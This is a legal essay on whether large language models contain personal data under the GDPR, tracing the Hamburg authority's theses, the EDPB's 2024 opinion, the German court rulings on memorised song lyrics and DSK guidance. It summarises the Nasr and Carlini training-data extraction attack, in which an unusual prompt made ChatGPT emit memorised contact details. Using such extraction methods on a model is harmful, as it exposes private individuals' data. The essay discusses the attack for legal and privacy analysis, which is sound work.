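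His test has three steps. The first is to ask who writes the prompts and who sees the answers. The second is to ask whether these people are reasonably likely, given their interest in doing so, to enter prompts that draw information about identifiable people from the model. The third is to check whether the information stays the same when the wording of the prompt changes and when the *temperature* changes, a setting that controls how often the system picks less probable tokens. An answer that keeps changing is probably a guess.

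Rosenthal tried this on GPT-4o, which reliably gave 14 June 1946 as Donald Trump's birthday. For the Austrian privacy activist Max Schrems, it gave 9, 14 and 3 October 1987 at three temperatures, from which Rosenthal concluded that the model contained the year and month but not the day. When he asked about "Maximilian Schrems", the model gave 11 October with a relatively high probability. He left open whether any of these dates was right. He ran only a few queries on one model, and a model may repeat the same wrong answer, but the results show that whether a model contains a person's data can depend on which fact about them is tested.

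This has practical advantages. A firm that uses an LLM only to translate manuals would have no data protection duties regarding the model, while the operator of a public chatbot would have some. Rosenthal thought that an operator must expect questions about public figures but could assume, until shown otherwise, that users will not ask about other people. That assumption is too generous, because people also look up applicants, landlords and themselves, and the operator of a chatbot with millions of users should expect this. The relative approach also makes a file's legal status depend on its owner's plans. If a company downloaded a model for translation and built a public chatbot with it a year later, the same parameters would become personal data in its hands.

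Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, classifies existing pretrained LLMs as personal data because someone is reasonably likely to identify at least some of the people in their training data. Pesch took this position in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, an August 2025 response to a BfDI consultation. The position builds on 2023 work by Pesch and Böhme, and Engeler and Rolfes took the same side in 2024. Pesch accepts that a model from which somebody can extract personal data may still be anonymous if identification is unlikely. For widely available models, however, Pesch considers identification highly probable or certain, because researchers keep trying to extract personal data and succeed.

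Pesch and Rosenthal are closer on the duties of an ordinary company than their starting points suggest. Pesch writes that a company using an LLM for specific tasks will usually not increase the risk from the pretrained model to a relevant extent, and that the assessment should focus on what the company itself does with data.

The strongest argument for the Hamburg position remains that applying the GDPR to language models would be impractical. Rosenthal shares part of this concern, because if every LLM always fell under the GDPR, anyone who stored one would become a controller, often without knowing that software on their computer included a model. Nolte and colleagues accept that access and erasure are hard to implement in a model but deny that this can decide whether the law applies. They are right about the definition of personal data, which has no exception for cases where compliance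 is difficult. These difficulties are better used to argue about what the law may reasonably demand of a controller, or to argue for changing the law.

The third thesis also depends less on the first than the Hamburg authority suggested. Rosenthal, too, treats training and use as separate activities with separate controllers, so a developer's breach does not automatically make everything a customer does unlawful. But he makes an exception where a model contains unlawfully obtained personal data and the customer uses them. In that case, the customer cannot simply treat the breach as the developer's responsibility.

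### How much effort does extraction take?

The Hamburg authority had a second argument in case its reading of "relate to" failed. Under the Court's case law, a means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour. The authority considered that extracting data from a model might be ruled out on both grounds. Extraction takes expertise that the average user lacks, and anyone who deliberately overcomes technical safeguards may commit an offence under section 202a of the German Criminal Code, on unauthorised access to specially protected data. A plausible output is also weak evidence that training data has been extracted, because a model can produce a true statement by chance. Only a comparison with the training data, which developers rarely publish, would show whether it had.

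Pesch and Rosenthal both replied that an attack is often unnecessary, because a question beginning "Who is" can be enough to obtain personal data from the training text. The test in Recital 26 also covers the means that other people are likely to use, not just those of the average user. The point about criminal law is limited too, since someone who has lawfully downloaded a model and asks it questions has no access barrier to overcome.

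Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) provide the best-known evidence on deliberate extraction in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They had nine open models generate a billion tokens each and searched the training data for matches, counting only word-for-word matches of at least 50 tokens. These made up between 0.16 and 1.4 per cent of the generated tokens. In a check on newly written news articles, they had found no chance overlap with earlier text longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain copies of at least 50 tokens, though it may still explain a short true answer such as a date.

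The researchers then tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. When they adapted the prompts they had used on the open models, only 0.02 per cent of the output was memorised text. An unusual prompt that made the model abandon its conversational style produced more than 10,000 different memorised passages for 200 dollars in fees. The researchers checked 15,000 outputs for contact details, names with birthdays and similar information, and found such details that the model had memorised in 16.9 per cent. One output was a person's email signature. Not all of these details are personal data under the GDPR, since a fax number may belong to a company, but they included information about dozens of individuals. This qualifies Rosenthal's assumption that models mainly retain information about public figures that appears often in their training data.

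The Hamburg authority replied that the 200 dollars paid only for 25 million queries and left out the researchers' expertise, time and salaries, as well as the comparison with nine terabytes of text. The authority confused two experiments, because Nasr and colleagues made the 25 million queries to a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The main point of the reply still has merit. The evaluation took three weeks on a machine with 176 processor cores, and the method produced details about random people, not about someone the researchers had chosen.

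But most of that effort went into measuring memorisation at scale. A person who has obtained an address can check it with a search engine. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, compared with 70 in their nine-terabyte dataset. The random selection also doesn't help the Hamburg argument much, because a model contains personal data if it contains data about *any* identifiable person. It matters more for an access request, where a particular person wants to know what the model holds about them.

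The study also shows that a chatbot may still contain training text that it rarely repeats. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave the chat model everything but the ending of each. It supplied the exact ending in 3.5 per cent of cases, while the related Instruct model did so in 75 per cent. The chat model's training in conversation had hidden the passages without removing them. Against the claim that models store nothing, Nasr and colleagues calculated that one open model with six billion parameters could output nearly a gigabyte of training text, which had to be somewhere in its parameters.

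OpenAI had 90 days to react before the researchers published, and their prompt worked only on that model. More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but does not show how much personal data current models contain. Pesch stated in 2025 that researchers had extracted training data, including personal data, from all relevant pretrained LLMs. The five studies cited for this, three of them from 2021 to 2023, can hardly cover every relevant model. Pesch also conceded that nobody can yet extract training data efficiently and systematically, and that the total amount is unforeseeable. This uncertainty does not support a general claim that extraction is too difficult, and under the GDPR the controller has to demonstrate compliance.

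### Song lyrics in the parameters

A German court has since decided that a language model can contain its training texts, though in a copyright case. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued two OpenAI companies over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court Munich I largely ruled in its favour. According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the court was convinced that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in versions 4 and 4o of the models behind ChatGPT. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics, and that the court held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the outputs.

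The court found one reproduction in the model and another in the answer to the user. It accepted that the exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, covers copies made while assembling training material. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the exception did not extend to training the model.

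The appeal against the judgment was still pending at the end of July 2026, when the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that GEMA had won a second case before the same court, against the music generator Suno. That judgment was not final either. In it, the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works with some loss, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). An English court had reached the opposite result for an image generator.

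If the Munich findings are upheld on appeal, they will weaken the factual part of the Hamburg argument. Song lyrics pass through a tokeniser like any other text, so finding them in the parameters contradicts the claim that training leaves only general linguistic patterns. The legal part would remain open, because copyright law and the GDPR apply different tests. A copyright court looks for the original elements of a work in the copy and does not need to decide whether the text relates to a living person, whether anyone can identify that person, or how much effort this would take. The Munich court did dismiss claims based on personality rights, but as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes, these concerned the false attribution of altered lyrics.

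Models also memorise famous lyrics easily because many websites repeat them word for word, whereas a private person's address may appear on only one page. The judgment therefore cannot show that a model has retained such an address. A court hearing a data protection case would need evidence about the address itself, or at least about comparable data in the same model.

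## How European and German authorities answered, 2024 to 2026

On 4 September 2024, seven weeks after the Hamburg paper appeared, the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models. The Irish authority supervises many of the large American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The Hamburg authority's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025), describes large social networks' plans to train AI on their users' posts as the background to the request. The Irish authority told the EDPB that the national authorities had no common position. Its first question, whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data, closely resembled the first Hamburg thesis.

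The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), adopted on 17 December. The opinion is addressed to the supervisory authorities, which should take "utmost account" of it, and does not bind courts. It still carries more weight than a DSK paper, because if an authority does not follow it, article 65 of the GDPR allows another authority concerned or the European Commission to refer the matter back to the EDPB, which can then issue a binding decision.

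### When a model is anonymous

The EDPB held that a model can never be anonymous if it is designed to provide personal data about people in its training data. One example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate that person's voice.

With other models, information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. The EDPB considers its mathematical form irrelevant, since encoded information can still relate to a person. Extracted information can be personal data even if it is inaccurate. The EDPB thus rejects the Hamburg paper's inference that a model's contents do not relate to any person because they are tokens and numbers.

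A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data the developer used in training, there is an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and of someone obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else, including someone with unauthorised access to the model, is reasonably likely to use.

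The word "any" makes this test very strict, because a model that exposes a few people's data fails even if the data of millions of others left no trace. A model that reliably names Angela Merkel's birthplace seems to fail, and it is hard to see how any general-purpose model that can answer ordinary questions about politicians could pass. The EDPB did not draw this conclusion about LLMs and insisted on a case-by-case assessment.

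The result may differ for a small internal model. The EDPB accepts that authorities may require less testing for a model that only employees can use than for one that anyone can download and attack by any method. However, the assessment must also cover direct access to the parameters, and a filter in the surrounding system does not protect against that.

### The evidence a developer must show

A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to support the claim with documents. The EDPB lists possible evidence without making any item compulsory or conclusive. The list begins with which data sources the developer chose or excluded, and whether it removed or pseudonymised personal data before training. Authorities should then look at the training method, audits and the results of simulated attacks, though passing these tests proves resistance only to the attacks they covered. Authorities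 may also compare the amount of training data with the number of parameters, as a model with many parameters and little data has more capacity to memorise.

The EDPB calls privacy-preserving training techniques crucial and names *differential privacy* as an example. This technique adds random noise during training, so that the finished model depends very little on any single record. In symbols, a training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible resulting models,

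Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the stronger the protection. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding one record can make a result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. But a person may appear in many records. If someone is mentioned on fifty web pages that count as separate records, adding all fifty could make a result up to 148 times (e^5) more likely. An authority therefore needs to know what the developer counted as one record. More noise usually makes the model less accurate.

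If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that effective measures were in place, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. In its 2024 report, the Hamburg authority called this a demanding standard that models do not generally meet in practice.

### Models trained unlawfully

The Irish authority also asked whether a breach in training affects the later use of a model. The EDPB distinguished three scenarios.

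1. The developer trains a model unlawfully, the model retains personal data, and the same developer uses it. If an authority orders the developer to delete the data, it cannot go on processing them. Otherwise the effect depends on the case, including whether training and use serve separate purposes. A developer that relies on legitimate interests must count the earlier breach in weighing them against the interests of the people concerned.

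2. Another organisation uses the model, which still contains personal data. This is the source of the duty to make enquiries that Bitkom passed on to companies. The check should cover where the data came from and any finding of an infringement. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act requires the provider to declare conformity with data protection law, but the EDPB does not treat this declaration as conclusive.

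3. The developer trains the model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous. If operating the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation, and the earlier breach does not affect it. The GDPR still applies to personal data that users later enter, and authorities can still act against the developer for the training.

For breaches in training, authorities can impose a fine or a temporary restriction, or order the developer to erase part of the data set. Where partial erasure is not possible, they can order the developer to erase the whole data set or even the model, if that is proportionate. They may consider that the developer could retrain the model instead.

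The EDPB did not address several matters that could change the result, including the rules on sensitive data in article 9. It did cite a Court of Justice judgment that applies the article 9 prohibition to a whole data set if someone collects sensitive and other data together, cannot separate them at the time of collection, and no exception applies. A developer that collects text from the web will have difficulty avoiding this problem, however well it justifies its legitimate interests.

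### What remained of the Hamburg theses

The opinion contradicts the first thesis as a general statement about LLMs. The law firm Loschelder (2025) read it the same way. A particular model may still be anonymous, but its developer must prove this.

The second thesis, that data subject rights cannot apply to the model, depends on the first and holds only for models that pass the test. The EDPB did not explain how a developer should answer an access request about parameters, but it said that people can demand erasure of unlawfully processed data under the conditions of article 17, and that authorities can order erasure without such a request.

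The Hamburg authority and the EDPB partly agree on the third thesis. Both require lawful training, and both hold that a breach in training does not affect the use of a model that contains no personal data. For all other models, the Hamburg authority had ruled out any effect on later use, whereas the EDPB considers an effect possible but does not presume it, and expects the user of the model to make enquiries.

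### What the Hamburg authority has said since

The Hamburg authority had helped the German representatives negotiate the EDPB's opinion. In its 2024 report, it admitted that its proposals had not always prevailed. It found the opinion helpful in places but thought the EDPB had specialised systems with a single, largely verifiable model in mind. It wrote that for current LLMs, the opinion partly raised more questions than it answered. The authority set out the three theses again in the report and did not withdraw them.

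The Hamburg authority may have changed its position more clearly in May 2025, at a hearing before the Higher Regional Court of Cologne. Pesch, citing two unnamed independent sources, reports that the authority explicitly gave up its view that LLMs contain no personal data. In the case, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW was trying to stop Meta from training its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. According to Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA* (2025), the case concerned both data protection and the EU's Digital Markets Act. The court ruled in Meta's favour on 23 May.

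This account is plausible but second-hand. Pesch also cites the authority's notice *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), which explained how users could object to the training. That advice fits either view, because the authority had always held that training must comply with the GDPR.

For the same reason, its attempt to stop Meta is weak evidence of its view of models. Taylor Wessing's *Meta vs Verbraucherzentrale NRW* (2025), citing press reports, says that the authority opened urgent proceedings shortly before the training began and gave Meta until 26 May to respond. Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order* says that on 27 May the authority decided, in agreement with the other German authorities, not to pursue them. Fuchs, the Hamburg commissioner, said that a halt in Germany alone was not a suitable way to resolve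 differing assessments for all of Europe, according to Brandstätter's *Meta can start AI training in Germany, Hamburg data watchdog says* (2025).

The Hamburg authority addresses this most directly in its annual report for 2025, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, where it writes that the EDPB's opinion "replaces" the impetus of the Hamburg theses and that the authority now applies the EDPB's requirements. The authority does not say that the theses were wrong, but it softens the first one by presenting them mainly as a distinction between the model as an engine and the AI system as a vehicle, with most of the risk arising in the vehicle.

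The practical focus has changed less than the theory. The authority argues that all three of the EDPB's scenarios require similar measures against the extraction of personal data from the system, and it concentrates its supervision on these measures. Fuchs (2025) likewise called for system-level safeguards even where the model is anonymous. The EDPB's opinion partly supports this argument, since it gives weight to filters and access limits. But the authority plays down the power to order changes to the model or its deletion, as well as the duty to check how the developer trained the model, which it considers almost impossible to fulfil for LLMs.

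Two cases in the 2025 report illustrate the new approach. The first is LLMoin, the Hamburg administration's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o in Microsoft's European cloud when the city extended it in 2024. The authority assessed the system against the EDPB's opinion and asked, among other things, what unlawful training would mean for the city. In October 2025 it concluded that filters and standing instructions limited the risk sufficiently, because only the administration's own staff use the system. Requests for correction or erasure are handled with a denylist (a list of blocked content) and a component that sorts users' requests by intent. The authority began to introduce LLMoin in its own office in November 2025.

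The second case concerns police software that detects suspicious movements on two Hamburg squares. Before the police passed on local footage for training, the authority considered whether anyone could recover it from the finished model. The Fraunhofer institute that develops the software replied that the model stores only abstract parameters and that recovery is practically impossible. The authority had no serious objections. It asked the same question as the EDPB, but the answer resembles the reasoning in the Hamburg paper of July 2024. The report cites only the developer's assurance that the footage can't practically be recovered.

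### The federal consultation

From 10 July to 31 August 2025, the BfDI consulted the public on personal data in AI models. Two of its officials, Bortnikov and Gosten, presented the results in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* (2026). They evaluated 30 submissions, more than half of them from companies and business associations.

One sixth of respondents said LLMs are never anonymous, and one sixth said they always are. The remaining two thirds wanted a risk-based assessment that depends on the context. Among public bodies, one treated LLMs as not anonymous in principle, while another considered them always anonymous because training breaks the text into tokens. The largest group of respondents, 37 per cent, called the risk of extraction real or high, and 27 per cent called it low. On data subject rights, 76 per cent favoured system-level measures such as filters, and only 4 per cent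 thought machine unlearning was usable.

These figures describe the opinions of a small, self-selected group and do not measure how much personal data LLMs contain. The preference for filters is unsurprising, since many respondents would have to pay for the alternatives. Still, the Hamburg thesis had little support even among those who would benefit from it. The industry association Bitkom, in *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), accepted case-by-case assessment and wanted developers to show that the likelihood of direct extraction is insignificant.

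The officials themselves said that personal data can be extracted from LLMs and that the view that LLMs are always anonymous contradicts the EDPB's opinion. On erasure, they reported the respondents' view that filters treat the symptoms and are currently the only practical option, but did not endorse filters as legally sufficient.

### The DSK and the reform of the GDPR

In October 2025 the DSK published its guidance on RAG systems, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). Adding a document store does not change the model, so an unlawfully trained model is still unlawfully trained when used in a RAG system. The DSK refers to the EDPB's second scenario and sets high requirements for using such a model lawfully. RAG may nevertheless reduce the risk, because the facts can come from documents the organisation controls. The organisation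 can then use a smaller model, which may have memorised less personal data.

The DSK says here that the model contains personal data and that their extraction is a risk. It assumes that organisations do not usually know which personal data their model contains. The model might therefore combine what it has memorised about a person with a document about the same person, without the user noticing. This could breach the rule that an organisation may use data only for compatible purposes. But the DSK still does not say that every LLM is personal data. It leaves open whether a given model is anonymous, and concedes that how to implement data subject rights in models is largely unsolved.

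By then the definition of personal data was under discussion. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice considered comments that an EU agency had collected from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors. The agency had replaced their names with codes before passing the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that such data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people who wrote the comments, even though the agency can identify them.

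This supports the relative approach that Rosenthal applied to LLMs, but the comparison is limited because Deloitte received codes without the key, whereas an LLM may output a statement together with the person's name. The judgment also does not support the Hamburg authority's narrow reading of "relate to", since the Court held that personal opinions relate to their authors by their nature.

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative definition of personal data to the GDPR. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else can. The proposal would also require developers to remove sensitive data they find in a model or, if this takes disproportionate effort, to prevent the data from appearing in outputs. The second rule would make no sense if models could not contain personal data. The European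 Parliament and the Council must agree to both changes.

In its resolution of 12 December 2025, *DSGVO-Reform*, the DSK broadly welcomed the aim of legal certainty for AI. It asked for specific legal bases, combined with clear prohibitions, and suggested three areas: collecting personal data from the web, reusing existing data to develop an organisation's own specialised models, and processing personal data *memorised in models* while the models are in operation. The last request presupposes that some models contain memorised personal data. The published text records no dissent from Hamburg or any other member.

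The DSK also wants organisations to tell people explicitly that an AI system processes their data. Where correcting or erasing data would take disproportionate effort, such as retraining an LLM from scratch, it asks the legislature to consider other safeguards that achieve the same purpose. The authorities thus maintain that the rights to correction and erasure extend to the model, but recognise that controllers often cannot fulfil them there.

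### A resident demands erasure

Suppose a city office runs a downloaded LLM on its own server to draft letters. Before the download, a court had found that the developer had no legal basis for training the model. A resident learns that the model, when asked about them by name, gives their former address and mentions an old insolvency. The developer confirms that both facts were in the training text, and the resident demands that the office erase them.

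| Question | Hamburg paper | DSK guidance | EDPB opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model contain the resident's data? | No | As a rule yes, because the facts were in the training text and appear in the output | Yes, because a simple query produces them |
| Does the unlawful training affect the office? | No | Yes, the office must ensure that the breach does not affect its own processing | Possibly, and the office could not ignore the court's finding |
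| Can the resident demand erasure from the model? | No, only from inputs and outputs | Yes, if the conditions of article 17 are met | Yes, if the conditions of article 17 are met |
| Is an output filter enough? | Yes, in practice | Generally not, except as a stopgap | Not decided; the authority chooses a proportionate measure |

Under the Hamburg paper, the office deletes the resident's data from stored prompts, answers and documents and uses a filter to block further output of them. The resident must ask the developer to erase the training data.

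The DSK's approach gives the resident a stronger right but leaves the office with few ways to fulfil it. The office cannot retrain the model to remove one person's data, and unlearning techniques may not work reliably. It can ask the developer for a corrected version and use a filter until that arrives, switch to another model, or delete the whole model file.

The case falls under the second scenario in the EDPB's opinion, so the office's check before the download matters. The office would struggle to show that this check was adequate, because it adopted the model despite a court finding. The supervisory authority would then weigh the gravity of the breach and the risk to the resident against the feasibility of a remedy. It might accept a filter for the time being or prohibit use of the model.

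Unlike a company, the office also cannot rely on legitimate interests when performing its tasks, because it is a public authority. The EDPB's detailed advice on that legal basis therefore does not help it directly. It needs a statutory basis for its use of AI. Hamburg created one in November 2024, but Hamburg's data protection authority criticised it as too general. The office could hardly rely on Article 17's exception for processing that is necessary for a public task, because it does not need to know about the resident's insolvency to draft letters.

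If the model had passed the EDPB's test for anonymity, the resident would be in the same position as under the Hamburg paper. The outcome can be similar even without a finding that the model is anonymous, as in the LLMoin case, where the Hamburg authority applied the EDPB's opinion and accepted blocking at system level. That case involved a cloud service and no comparable court ruling against the developer, so it does not determine what the office in the example would have to do.
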